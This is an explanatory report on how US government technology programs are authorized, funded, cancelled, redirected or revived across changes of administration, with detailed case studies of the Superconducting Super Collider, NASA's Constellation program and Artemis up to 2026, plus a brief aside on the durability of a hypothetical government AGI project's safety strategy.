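# Program cancellations and strategic reversals when administrations change

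## How a US federal technology program begins, changes and ends

Large US government technology programs usually take longer to finish than the president who starts them has in office. A president serves four years, or eight if re-elected, while a particle collider, a new kind of nuclear reactor or a program to land people on the Moon takes ten to thirty. Planners therefore have to plan for at least one later president who did not choose the program, and often two or three, as well as a Congress that faces elections every two years. Later officials have cancelled some of these programs, given others a new purpose and revived a few.

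Planners sometimes set their dates by the electoral calendar. The White House and NASA, the US space agency, want astronauts back on the Moon in 2028. Smith (2026), in *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, says the date is meant to get them there before Chinese astronauts and before President Donald Trump leaves office. Most programs can't move that fast, so they have to survive a change of administration (the president and the officials the president appoints).

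### From statute to contract

A program normally begins with an authorization, a law that creates it or permits spending on it but does not supply the money. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, explains that Congress may later fund an authorized program at a lower level than the law names, or not at all, even where the law calls for "not less than" a certain sum. Congress can also keep funding a program whose authorization has expired. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require authorization to come first, and the two chambers can waive those rules. An authorization therefore gives a program limited protection, because an agency can be legally required to run a program without having the money to do so.

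Authorizations also became shorter during the twentieth century. In 1965 the federal budget director told Congress that at the end of the Second World War about 95 percent of programs, excluding one-time projects, had long-term or indefinite authorizations. Twenty years later almost a third of the budget depended on laws that Congress had to renew every year. At each renewal, Congress can rewrite a program's goals or let it lapse. The law that set up the Department of Energy, home to many of the country's colliders and reactor projects, requires Congress to authorize the department's money every year. Saturno points out that Congress can ignore that requirement by appropriating the money anyway.

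The next step is the president's annual budget request to Congress, which proposes a sum for each program. A president who wants to end a program can request no money for it. Congress can disagree, as it recently has over NASA. For fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the White House requested $18.8 billion, a cut of 24 percent according to *Congress rejects President Trump's deep NASA budget cuts* (2026). Congress provided $24.4 billion. The White House requested $18.8 billion again for 2027. By mid-November 2026, a House committee had proposed $24.4 billion and a Senate subcommittee $24.9 billion, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

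A budget request that Congress later rejects can still do harm if an agency acts on it early. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accused NASA of carrying out the proposed cuts for 2026 before Congress rejected almost all of them, and called the damage irrevocable. This is the opposition party's account, but it is plausible that early cuts can do lasting harm, because a later appropriation does not bring back a team that has already dispersed.

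The decisive step is the appropriation, the law that supplies the money, usually for one year. Congress can end a program by giving it no money, or change it by attaching conditions. These can forbid an agency to spend money on a task that another law requires, or to shut a program down.

Congress often fails to pass its spending bills before the fiscal year starts and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly holds spending at the previous level. As of November 24, 2026, Congress had passed none of the twelve regular appropriations bills for fiscal 2027, and the stopgap then in force was due to expire on December 11. Smith notes that, without an exception, a new stopgap would hold Artemis, the current Moon program, at $7.8 billion, below the $8.5 billion the White House requested.

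Flat funding is a particular problem for construction projects, whose costs climb steeply in the middle years. One example is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that was under construction in Texas in the early 1990s. *Federal Research* (1993), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that yearly funding limits would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion to the collider's cost and lengthen its schedule. Legislators can therefore weaken a program without voting to end it, and the higher cost becomes an argument against it.

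Once it has the money, the agency signs contracts. Almost all of them let the government stop the work whenever stopping is in the government's interest, a right called termination for convenience. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, lists a change of administration among the events that can change what the government wants to buy. According to its report *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025), the government pays for work already done, with a reasonable profit on it, and for the costs of winding down. It does not owe the profit that the contractor expected on the unfinished work unless the contractor can prove bad faith, which courts very rarely find.

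GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) examined weapons contracts worth over $100 million that the Pentagon had fully terminated after 1995. Eight had usable data, and none of those had cost more to end than to complete. This is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by defenders of troubled programs, that stopping would cost more than finishing. The sample is small, though, and contains only contracts that officials did decide to end. A contract two months from completion might cost more to end, but officials seldom cancel those. GAO also noted that money already spent is gone whether the work stops or continues, so officials should not base the decision on it.

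### What a new president can do alone

A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, which are directives to the executive branch with the force of law, without anyone's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces one policy through four presidents. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within about a month of the new president taking office. If a program's rules rest only on an executive order, a new president can revoke them in the same way.

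How hard a policy is to undo depends on its legal form, according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. A president can revoke an executive order immediately. A regulation generally takes longer to undo because the agency has to go through the rulemaking process again. A president cannot repeal a statute without Congress. Executive orders cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated, and they do not always achieve their purpose. Obama issued one in his first week as a step toward closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open when the Congressional Research Service wrote in 2024.

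The president can also replace political appointees, the officials who lead agencies and normally leave with the president who chose them. Congress used to protect some agencies from this by putting them under commissioners whom the president could fire only for a stated cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the 1935 precedent that allowed this protection (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). People who design long programs now have one fewer way to keep those programs' leaders in place. The Federal Reserve kept its protection (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

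A president acting alone cannot lawfully cancel money that Congress has appropriated. Refusing to spend such money, or delaying spending it, is called impoundment. For most of US history, impoundment caused little trouble. Thomas Jefferson left $50,000 for gunboats unspent in 1803 because events on the Mississippi had made them less urgent. Richard Nixon used impoundment on a much larger scale to curtail programs he opposed, freezing an estimated $10 billion to $18 billion. Congress responded by passing the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

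Congressional Research Service's *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) explains that a president who wants to permanently cancel appropriated money must send Congress a special message proposing the cancellation, called a rescission. The administration may then hold the money for 45 days, not counting longer recesses, but must release it if Congress has not passed a law canceling it by then. The White House has twice tested this rule by sending the message so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, most recently over almost $1 billion in September 2026, as CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026) reported.

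A president may also propose a deferral, which delays spending no later than the end of the fiscal year. Since 1987 the law has allowed deferrals only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings through efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically permits one, so opposition to a program is not a permitted reason. Enforcement is weak because, although the act lets the head of GAO sue, no court has firmly settled whether GAO may bring such cases. The only suit under the act, in 1975, ended when the agency resumed spending.

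All of this applied at once to NASA's Constellation program, an earlier effort to carry astronauts to the Moon. In December 2009, Congress appropriated about $3.7 billion for space exploration and barred NASA from using it to end any part of Constellation or start anything new until a later appropriations law allowed it. On February 1, 2010, Obama proposed canceling the program in his budget request. He sent no special message, so NASA had to keep spending.

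In June NASA's administrator told Congress that ending the contracts could cost $994 million. Once NASA allowed for that liability, the program was $991 million short for the rest of the year. The agency would slow the work instead of stopping it, favoring skills and technology that could serve the president's new plan over hardware that only Constellation could use.

Members of Congress had already asked GAO whether NASA was breaking the law. GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration—Constellation Program and Appropriations Restrictions, Part II* (2010) concluded that it was not, because a shift in priorities did not amount to termination. By June 30 NASA had committed 83 percent of the year's exploration money, against 73 percent in each of the two previous years, and it was still funding all five parts of the program. Under that reading, the new administration could begin to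 steer the program toward its own plan even though Congress had prohibited termination about as plainly as it could. GAO reported in 2011 that doubt over who would bear the termination costs had disrupted work at some contractors.

### Four outcomes

News reports often use "cancelled" for several different events.

- Cancellation ends a program before it has delivered its intended result. Congress did this to the Super Collider in 1993, through an appropriations law that, according to Department of Energy's *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request*, included $640 million to shut the project down.
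- Redirection changes a program's goal or design while its money, staff or contracts continue. In April 2010 Obama proposed to keep Orion, Constellation's crew capsule, as an escape vehicle.
- Renaming changes the label. The US government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.
- Revival brings a cancelled program back, under its old name or a new one. Artemis has taken up Constellation's goal of returning Americans to the Moon.

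The boundaries are not always clear. Renaming a program can also redirect it to a new purpose, a change that is visible only in its budget and daily work. A revived program may pursue the original goal without the original engineers.

### Four questions, and the trouble with timing

Four questions help in judging any of these cases. Who made the decision? Did turnover (a change in who controls the presidency, Congress or a governing coalition) cause it, or did the two merely coincide? What did the country lose? What survived?

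The official who proposes ending a program often lacks the power to end it. In 2010 the president proposed to cancel Constellation, but Congress had banned the cancellation and only Congress could lift the ban. The losses from a cancellation include the money already spent, the cost of closing the program down, years of work, and people who leave for other jobs. GAO noted, however, that the Pentagon can move materials and technology from a cancelled program to other efforts, or finish a limited part of the original work.

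Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because a cancellation early in a new administration looks like the new president's doing even if the timing is a coincidence. New administrations took office in 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Their first two years add up to 12 of the 34 years from 1993 through 2026, so about 35 percent of cancellations would fall in those years even if they happened at random.

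A program that ends soon after a new president takes office was not necessarily ended by the new administration. Congress voted to end the Super Collider in October 1993, nine months into Clinton's presidency. Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the decision "a devastating blow to basic research" in a statement that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) published at the time. GAO (1994) attributed the vote to rising costs, reports of poor management and worry about the federal deficit.

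Constellation is harder to classify. A new president proposed ending it, which is evidence that turnover was a cause. But GAO had also reported that the program was at risk of missing its cost and schedule goals, and a Republican successor to George W. Bush might have ended it too. The evidence that turnover caused a change is strongest when a new administration asks for the change, the old one had backed the program, and the program's cost and progress had not recently worsened. Even then, a single case is weak evidence, so some researchers compare the survival of many programs at once.

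### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some people have proposed that the US government build it in a project of its own. Such a project would need a safety strategy, with rules for testing its systems, for deciding when to stop, and for who may overrule those decisions. The strategy would have to outlast the officials who wrote it, since their successors might have to decide whether to stop. Unlike a half-built collider, which is harmless once the money runs out, a trained AI system keeps its abilities. A new administration could also redirect the project by keeping its computers, staff and budget but dropping the tests. If the strategy rested on an executive order, the new president could do this on the first day in office.

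## The Superconducting Super Collider, cancelled in 1993

Congress ended the Super Collider in October 1993, nine months after Bill Clinton replaced George H. W. Bush, but the change of president does not appear to have caused the cancellation. Bush supported the project, yet the House voted to end it in June 1992, while he was still in office. A year later, Clinton asked Congress in writing to keep funding it.

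### The machine and its backers

Physicists wanted the collider largely to learn why particles have mass. The Standard Model, their theory of matter and three of the four fundamental forces, predicted a particle called the Higgs boson, which they expected to be too heavy for any existing machine to produce. The Super Collider would have sent two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and smashed them together at 40 trillion electron volts. According to GAO's *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), about 10,000 magnets, cooled almost to absolute zero, would have bent and focused the beams. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, later built the Large Hadron Collider with a design energy of 14 trillion electron volts, about a third as much.

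President Ronald Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider in January 1987. The historian Riordan (2016) describes it as an attempt to restore American leadership in a field where Europe was catching up. More than half the states took steps to compete for the site. In November 1988, days after George H. W. Bush won the presidency, the Energy Department chose Waxahachie, in Bush's home state of Texas. Although the choice looked political, the historian Kevles notes in *Good-bye to the SSC* that a National Academy of Sciences committee had ranked the site outstanding on every major criterion. Texas had also promised $1 billion.

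### Why the cost rose

The early estimates are hard to compare. GAO's *Super Collider Estimates and Germany's Industrially Produced Magnets* (1991) warned that some left out costs or covered different periods. Rezendes (1993), a GAO director, reviewed the main official figures for Congress in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*. The Los Angeles Times (1991) and an American Physical Society history, *October 1993*, give others.

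| Date | Estimate | What it included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1987 | $4.4 billion | Construction without the detectors that record the collisions | American Physical Society |
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | Detectors as well; completion in 1996 | Rezendes, American Physical Society |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | The $4.4 billion figure adjusted for inflation; Congress accepted this total | Los Angeles Times, Kevles |
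| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Design changes and higher labor and construction costs; completion in 1999; about $1.2 billion left out | Rezendes, Los Angeles Times |
| May 1993 | Over $11 billion | The 1991 figure, the missing $1.2 billion and a three-year delay | Rezendes |
| 1993 | $11.5 billion | An Energy Department review with larger safety and contingency margins | American Physical Society |

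Design changes explain most of the jump to $8.25 billion. In late 1989 it became clear that the collider might not reach its intended collision rate, and that reducing the risk would cost roughly $2 billion. One change widened the opening in the magnets by a centimeter. *The Superconducting Super Collider*, an account by the Houston television station KHOU based on interviews with people who worked on the project, puts the cost of this change at $1 billion.

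Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the accelerator laboratory SLAC, proposed lowering the energy to 35 TeV, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel unanimously chose to keep 40 TeV. Riordan thinks the choice was partly political, because a weaker American machine would have made it easier for Congress to ask why the country didn't join CERN's project.

The estimated cost later rose from $8.25 billion to $11 billion. About $1.2 billion of the increase was for costs that the Energy Department had always expected but had left out of the total, including $543 million for detectors. The rest came from the yearly funding limits in Clinton's first budget, which lengthened construction by three years. The increase had little to do with the design, and neither part was an overrun in the usual sense.

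The collider's price could have kept growing. Its laboratory calculated that if federal funding stayed at $550 million a year, it could not finish the machine as planned, because overhead and inflation would eventually take up most of the money. The Clinton administration planned $551 million for 1995 and no large increase until 1998. Congress had held funding down under Bush too. In 1992 he requested about $650 million, and a House committee offered $483.7 million.

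Poor management is harder to quantify. The main contractor, Universities Research Association, was a nonprofit group of research universities with no procedures for running a project of this size. Its contract required a system for tracking cost and schedule, but the association gave the system low priority and produced the first monthly report in December 1992, almost four years after winning the contract. Rezendes told Congress in June 1993 that the numbers were still unreliable. The Energy Department projected that architecture, engineering and ordinary construction would cost $630 million more than the $1.25 billion baseline.

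The project also had staffing problems. According to Raddick's report on a later panel of people involved in the project, former deputy director Thomas Kirk said that the manager overseeing the magnet designers had no experience with magnets. The contractor's documents listed up to $2 billion in possible further cost increases, of which officials considered $600 million likely. The project's $843 million contingency fund might have covered the likely increases, so the damage to Congress's trust was probably greater than the damage to the budget. Riordan credits a new project manager with controlling costs better from 1992, but many in Congress already thought the project was out of control.

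### The votes

Opponents tried to stop the collider by amending the annual energy and water spending bill, so its supporters had to win the vote again every year. The table combines roll calls from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, with counts from the American Physical Society and Kevles.

| Date | Chamber | To end or cut | To keep | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 93 | 330 | Voteview |
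| 1991 | House | 165 | 251 | American Physical Society |
| July 1991 | Senate | 37 | 62 | Voteview |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 232 | 181 | Voteview |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 32 | 62 | Voteview |
| June 24, 1993 | House | 280 | 150 | Kevles |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 42 | 57 | Voteview |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 282 | 143 | Kevles |

The House's 1992 vote to end the collider surprised both sides. It came soon after a balanced-budget amendment to the Constitution fell nine votes short in the House. Leon Panetta, the Democrat who chaired the House Budget Committee, voted against the collider and argued that members wanted to show they could deal with the deficit without an amendment, according to Physics Today's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992). Bush could not keep his party behind the project, and 79 Republicans joined 152 Democrats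 and one independent in voting to end it. The Senate saved the project, and negotiators from the two chambers then put the money back in the final bill, which Bush signed that October.

In 1993 the negotiators tried to do the same by approving the full $640 million, but this time the House refused. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) describes how members voted 264 to 159 against a motion that would have avoided a direct vote on the collider, then sent the bill back with instructions to end the project. Two days later the negotiators gave in.

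When the project was cancelled, the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion on it. Workers had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel, but more than 80 percent of the project was still to be built. The Energy Department estimated in March 1994 that closing it down would cost $568 million, and GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994) notes that the estimate left out Texas's demand for a $539 million refund. A chemical manufacturer bought the site in 2012. According to the American Physical Society, the cancellation did not lead to more money for other areas of physics. American particle physicists instead took a larger part in CERN's collider, where the Higgs boson was discovered in 2012.

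### Did the change of president matter?

Roy Schwitters, the physicist who directed the project, blames Clinton. "Bush supported it and Clinton didn't," he told KHOU. Milner (2017), a physicist who worked at the laboratory, also writes in *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* that Clinton withdrew support, and points to party conflict over a large project in a state that favored the other side.

Clinton never publicly withdrew his support for the collider. On June 16, 1993, he told the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee of his "continuing support" in *Letter to Representative William H. Natcher on the Superconducting Super Collider* (Clinton, 1993). He wrote that abandoning the collider would signal that the United States was compromising its leadership in basic science, and he defended the slower schedule as a way to control costs. Vice President Al Gore lobbied twelve Texas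 Democrats by telephone the next day. The White House also told the House in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (1993) that the administration would "strongly oppose" any amendment to end the funding. When Clinton signed the bill that ended the project, he called the termination "a serious loss" for high-energy physics.

Schwitters's claim is better supported if he means that Clinton did not try very hard. Physics Today (1993) reported that the administration pressed Congress less for the collider than for the space station, which the House saved that June by a single vote. Riordan found White House memos from March 1993 advising Clinton not to ask Japan's prime minister for a $1 billion contribution. National Security Council staff worried that Japan would conclude from the request that Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the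 letter requesting the money. Riordan thinks a contribution of that size might have saved the project.

Bush had not secured the foreign money either. Accounts differ on how hard he tried. KHOU reports that he went to Japan in 1992 hoping for $1 billion, while Raddick reports that Bush's advisers suggested approaching Japanese leaders and he did not ask. The Energy Department needed $1.7 billion from abroad, but by January 1993 it was confident of only $400 million.

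The House votes are the best evidence against blaming the new president. Between 1991 and June 1992, the number of members voting to end the collider rose from 165 to 232, with the same president and almost the same House. By June 1993, after the election, it had risen by another 48. Most of the shift therefore came before the change of administration. To reverse the final vote, Clinton would have had to persuade 70 members to switch. A re-elected Bush might have lobbied harder, but he had already lost the June 1992 House vote.

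Turnover in Congress had a small effect. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's chief defender in the Senate, blamed the new House members, many of whom had promised voters to cut spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) reports that 81 of the 113 who voted in October opposed the project. But Kevles found that returning members also opposed it, by 200 to 111. If the freshmen had split in the same proportion, about 73 of them would have voted against it, so their greater opposition accounts for roughly eight votes. The freshmen are therefore an unlikely explanation for a margin of 139, though these figures don't show how the members they replaced would have voted.

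Kevles thinks the end of the Cold War mattered more than the freshmen in Congress or the shortfall in foreign funding. For decades, Congress had paid for particle physics partly to guard against the Soviet Union making an important discovery first. Senator Dave Durenberger, a Minnesota Republican, said in 1993 that he would have kept funding the collider if the country still faced such a rival and the project would strengthen national security. The timing fits Kevles's view, since the Soviet Union broke up between the House votes of 1991 and 1992.

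That explanation is incomplete, because the space station faced the same Congress and survived. The station supported more jobs in more places, whereas most of the collider's procurement money went to five states. Kevles also gives weight to this difference.

Kirk denied that the rising estimate killed the collider, pointing out that other physics projects had doubled in cost and still been funded. But cost mattered because a 1990 budget law had capped the part of federal spending that includes research, so money for the collider could reduce funding for other science. Physicists in other fields, some of them Nobel laureates, testified against it. The $8.25 billion estimate was already public when the House voted to keep the project in 1991, so that increase cannot by itself explain the reversal a year later. A recession, anger over the deficit and the lack of foreign partners made the same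 price harder to defend.

### How CERN finished its collider

The Large Hadron Collider also went over budget. Its estimated cost rose from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. CERN was established by treaty, and its member countries share the cost. A council representing their ministries oversees the laboratory, usually decides by consensus, and dealt with a large overrun that emerged in 2001. The project did not face an annual vote on whether to continue it, and no single legislature controlled all the money. Milner wants the United States to join a similar treaty organization before it builds another large laboratory, because Congress could otherwise end a project in any of some 20 annual funding votes.

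CERN's system also made the Large Hadron Collider harder to start. The council had to consider the machine's effect on other European science, so scientists in other fields could press their objections before approval. Many of their American counterparts objected to the Super Collider in congressional hearings after the government had already chosen a site and started spending. CERN's council withheld approval until countries outside CERN, including Japan and the United States, had promised money or equipment. By 1996, more than 20 nations were backing the machine.

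CERN had other advantages besides the treaty. It put the new machine in an existing 27-kilometer tunnel and already had an experienced team, led by Lyndon Evans, a physicist who had spent decades working on proton colliders. Riordan and his coauthors estimate that building in Texas, instead of beside the existing Fermilab laboratory in Illinois, added about $2 billion to the Super Collider's cost. Riordan believes that a 20 TeV collider, or a billion-dollar extension of existing facilities, would probably have survived Congress even without a treaty. The Super Collider's official cost estimate had doubled with less than a fifth of the work done, and CERN's members never faced an overrun that large.

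## US human spaceflight goals from Apollo to Artemis

Presidents have repeatedly changed the destination of US human spaceflight, from the Moon to Earth orbit, back to the Moon, to an asteroid, and to the Moon again, but Congress has never ended human spaceflight outright the way it ended the Super Collider. Much of the hardware stayed the same through the later changes, as did most of the companies and NASA centers that build it.

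### From Apollo to the space station

NASA began scaling back its Moon program before Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. The agency's budget had peaked in 1966, under Lyndon Johnson, and in 1968 NASA decided to build no more Saturn V rockets, the only ones that could carry a crew to the Moon. Because the supply of rockets was now fixed, NASA canceled Apollo 20 in January 1970 so that its Saturn V could launch the Skylab space station. It canceled two more landings that September to save money. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972.

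Nixon's election explains the shift to the Space Shuttle better than it explains the end of Apollo. In 1969 a task group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle and eventually an expedition to Mars. Nixon approved only the shuttle, in January 1972, on the promise that it would make reaching orbit cheaper.

On July 20, 1989, twenty years after the first Moon landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed the Space Exploration Initiative, under which NASA would finish its planned space station, return to the Moon and go on to Mars. Cost estimates soon reached about $500 billion over two or three decades, and Congress refused most of the money Bush requested. Little of the plan remained by the time Clinton's administration dropped it. *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026), from the news site SpacePolicyOnline.com, also attributes the failure to funding.

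The space station was nearly canceled in 1993. Ronald Reagan had proposed it in 1984, and nine years later NASA had spent billions of dollars without launching any of it. Clinton ordered a cheaper redesign within weeks of taking office and chose a new design in June. On June 23, the House voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to end the station. The next day, the House voted by a wide margin to end the Super Collider.

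That autumn the administration brought in Russia as a partner. This gave the station a foreign policy purpose, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries. When opponents tried again to cancel it in June 1994, they lost 278 to 155. In this case the new president probably helped save the program by redirecting it.

### Constellation

George W. Bush revived the Moon goal in January 2004, a year after the shuttle Columbia broke up and killed its crew of seven. His Vision for Space Exploration directed NASA to retire the shuttle, return astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and later send them to Mars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of NASA* (January 2011), Congress wrote the 2020 date into law in a 2005 authorization act and endorsed the plan's broad goals in another in 2008. Republicans controlled Congress in 2005 and Democrats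 in 2008, so the goal had the support of both parties.

Constellation was the program to build the spacecraft. Smith (2010), in *NASA's Project Constellation*, describes its main parts:

- Ares I, a rocket for launching crews into low Earth orbit, used a lengthened Shuttle booster as its first stage. ATK made the booster, Boeing the upper stage and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne the upper-stage engine.
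- Orion, a Lockheed Martin capsule for four people, would first serve the International Space Station and later fly to lunar orbit.
- Ares V, a much larger rocket, would lift 414,000 pounds to low Earth orbit or send 157,000 pounds to the Moon.
- Altair, the lander, would ride on Ares V and meet Orion in Earth orbit before the two went on to the Moon together. NASA never chose a main contractor for it.

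All ten of NASA's field centers worked on the program.

Constellation was short of money from the start. The 2004 plan added only $1 billion to NASA's budget over five years and relied on the agency to free up the rest by ending other programs, above all the Shuttle. Later White House requests took back more than that $1 billion, and Congress appropriated even less than the White House requested. NASA estimated in 2004 that reaching the Moon would cost $64 billion, and in 2005 that it would cost $104 billion. In 2007 GAO estimated that the whole Vision would cost $230 billion over two decades. These estimates cover different things and are not directly comparable, but none of them fitted the budget. The first crewed flight of Ares I and Orion slipped from 2012 to 2015.

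In May 2009 Obama's administration announced a review led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin. The Augustine committee reported in October that human exploration beyond low Earth orbit was "not viable" under the existing budget plan, which would delay a Moon landing "well into the 2030s, if ever." It concluded that NASA needed about $3 billion more a year. It expected the first crewed flight in 2017 rather than 2015.

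The Congressional Budget Office had been less pessimistic that April. It calculated that NASA could meet its schedule with an extra $2 billion a year, or stay within its budget and land on the Moon about three years late. If that was right, Obama could have kept the goal without more money and accepted a landing in about 2023. By the committee's assessment, he would have been paying for a program that might never reach the Moon.

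Obama's budget request of February 2010 proposed cancelling Constellation and adding about $6 billion to NASA's budget over five years, rather than $3 billion a year. Private companies would carry astronauts to the space station, which NASA would keep using until at least 2020, and the agency would spend more on new technology. In April Obama added the goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid by 2025. NASA had spent about $9 billion on Constellation by then, and the White House requested another $2.5 billion to close it down.

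Congress had already used an annual appropriations law to bar NASA from ending any part of Constellation. On October 11, 2010, Obama signed the NASA Authorization Act, which replaced the program, but the stopgap laws that funded the government that autumn and winter extended the ban. NASA therefore had to start the new program while continuing the old one. Its inspector general estimated that if the ban lasted through September 2011, NASA would spend $575 million on work it would otherwise have dropped. Congress lifted the ban in April 2011.

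The 2010 act was a compromise. Obama got commercial crew flights, a longer life for the station and the end of Ares I. Congress kept Orion, under the name Multi-Purpose Crew Vehicle, and ordered NASA to build a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), at once. NASA was to use, where practicable, existing contracts and workers and parts from the Shuttle and Ares I. Congress wanted the rocket working by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

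Democrats held both chambers in 2010, so President Obama's own party helped overrule him. Geography was probably a bigger factor than ideology, since members of both parties had Constellation work in their states.

Constellation was short of money before Obama took office. Any successor to Bush would have had to find billions more each year, accept a long delay or cut the program. A different president might have kept the Moon as the goal, or kept Ares I and given up something else. The change of president is a good explanation for the choice of an asteroid as the destination and the reliance on private companies, but it only partly explains why Constellation ended.

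### An asteroid, then the Moon again

In 2013 NASA scaled down its plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. Instead, a robotic spacecraft would capture a small asteroid and bring it close to the Moon, where a crew in Orion could examine it. Two years later the agency settled for a boulder from a larger asteroid. Donald Trump's first budget request, in 2017, proposed ending that mission, and in December he directed NASA to return astronauts to the Moon. In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence set a deadline of 2024, which would have been Trump's last full year in office if he had won re-election in 2020. NASA named the program Artemis two months later.

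Joe Biden's White House endorsed Artemis in February 2021, about two weeks after he became president. This broke with the two previous Democratic presidents, Clinton and Obama, who had each dropped a Republican predecessor's Moon plan. By 2021 NASA had built the first SLS and was testing it, whereas Constellation was still years from flying a crew when Obama took office in 2009. China was also preparing its own Moon landing. Either factor could explain why Biden kept the program, but it is unclear from the record which one did.

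President Biden kept the goal of returning astronauts to the Moon but not the target date. By mid-2025, the first landing had slipped to early 2028, according to *NASA Strengthens Artemis* (NASA, 2026).

### The 2026 changes

The largest changes to Artemis came under the president who had started it. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and issued a new national space policy that December, with a landing due by 2028. Jared Isaacman, a businessman who had paid for his own flights to orbit, became NASA's administrator the same month. On February 27, 2026, he announced a new plan, and on March 24 he added to it:

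- Artemis III, which had been the first landing, would instead test docking with commercial landers in low Earth orbit in 2027.
- NASA would stop work on a more powerful upper stage for SLS and on the second launch tower that the upgraded rocket needed. It would keep flying a rocket close to the existing version.
- Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, would give way to a base on the surface.
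- Artemis IV and Artemis V would both land astronauts in 2028.

Isaacman mainly argued that NASA launched SLS too rarely. More than three years passed between its first and second flights, and hydrogen leaks from the first campaign came back during preparations for the second. He argued that changing the rocket again would make the gaps longer. He told senators that under the old plan, the next launch after Artemis II would have come in late 2028 (Isaacman, 2026, *Statement of Jared Isaacman*).

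The new plan also addressed a safety criticism by adding a test in Earth orbit before the landing. According to The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside adviser to NASA, was among those who thought the agency was attempting too many new things at once between a flight around the Moon and a landing. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, supported more frequent launches but asked how NASA would meet its existing safety requirements.

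Isaacman blamed "the decisions of previous administrations" for the state of the program, but Trump's first administration made some of those decisions. NASA signed contracts for the second launch tower, Gateway's living quarters and an adapter for the larger rocket between 2017 and 2019. It added the upper stage to a Boeing contract in February 2017, a month after Trump first took office, though Congress had ordered that stage in 2015, under Obama.

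Gateway had more legal protection than most programs. The White House proposed cancelling it in 2025, and Congress responded with $2.6 billion in that year's budget law, which defined Gateway as an outpost in lunar orbit. NASA therefore calls the project "paused," but in April 2026 it ordered the builder of Gateway's living quarters to stop work. Similarly, in 2010, when Congress had barred NASA from ending Constellation, Smith noted that people had begun to speak of "restructuring" it.

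The White House still requested $750 million of the Gateway money for 2027 while proposing to turn the project into the foundation of a Moon base, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*. It is doubtful that NASA can legally spend money meant for an orbiting outpost on a base on the ground. But Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had put the money into the law, welcomed the Moon base without mentioning Gateway, which weakens the law's condition that the money go to Gateway.

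Foreign partners did not save Gateway either, although they had helped sustain CERN's collider and the International Space Station. Europe, Japan, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were contributing to Gateway. Five days before the March announcement, the head of the European Space Agency said that NASA had not briefed him on the plans. The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* (2026) reports that many parts designed for Gateway may be hard to adapt to the lunar surface.

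House members introduced the *NASA Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose chapter on exploration opens with a section on "continuity of purpose." Isaacman announced his first round of changes within weeks.

### What the inspector general found

NASA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal auditor, examined four of the projects that NASA had decided to cancel or reuse and found that their contracts had together grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion (*Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination*, 2026).

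| Project and contractor | Original value and delivery date | Value and contract delivery date when NASA stopped work | OIG projection if work had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage (Boeing) | $962 million; March 2021 | Almost $2 billion; no date | $3.7 billion; November 2028 |
| Universal Stage Adapter, which joins the upper stage to Orion and holds cargo (Dynetics) | $131 million; August 2021 | Almost $353 million; September 2028 | $497 million; May 2030 |
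| Mobile Launcher 2, the second launch tower (Bechtel) | $383 million; March 2023 | Almost $1.6 billion; May 2026 | $2 billion; December 2026 |
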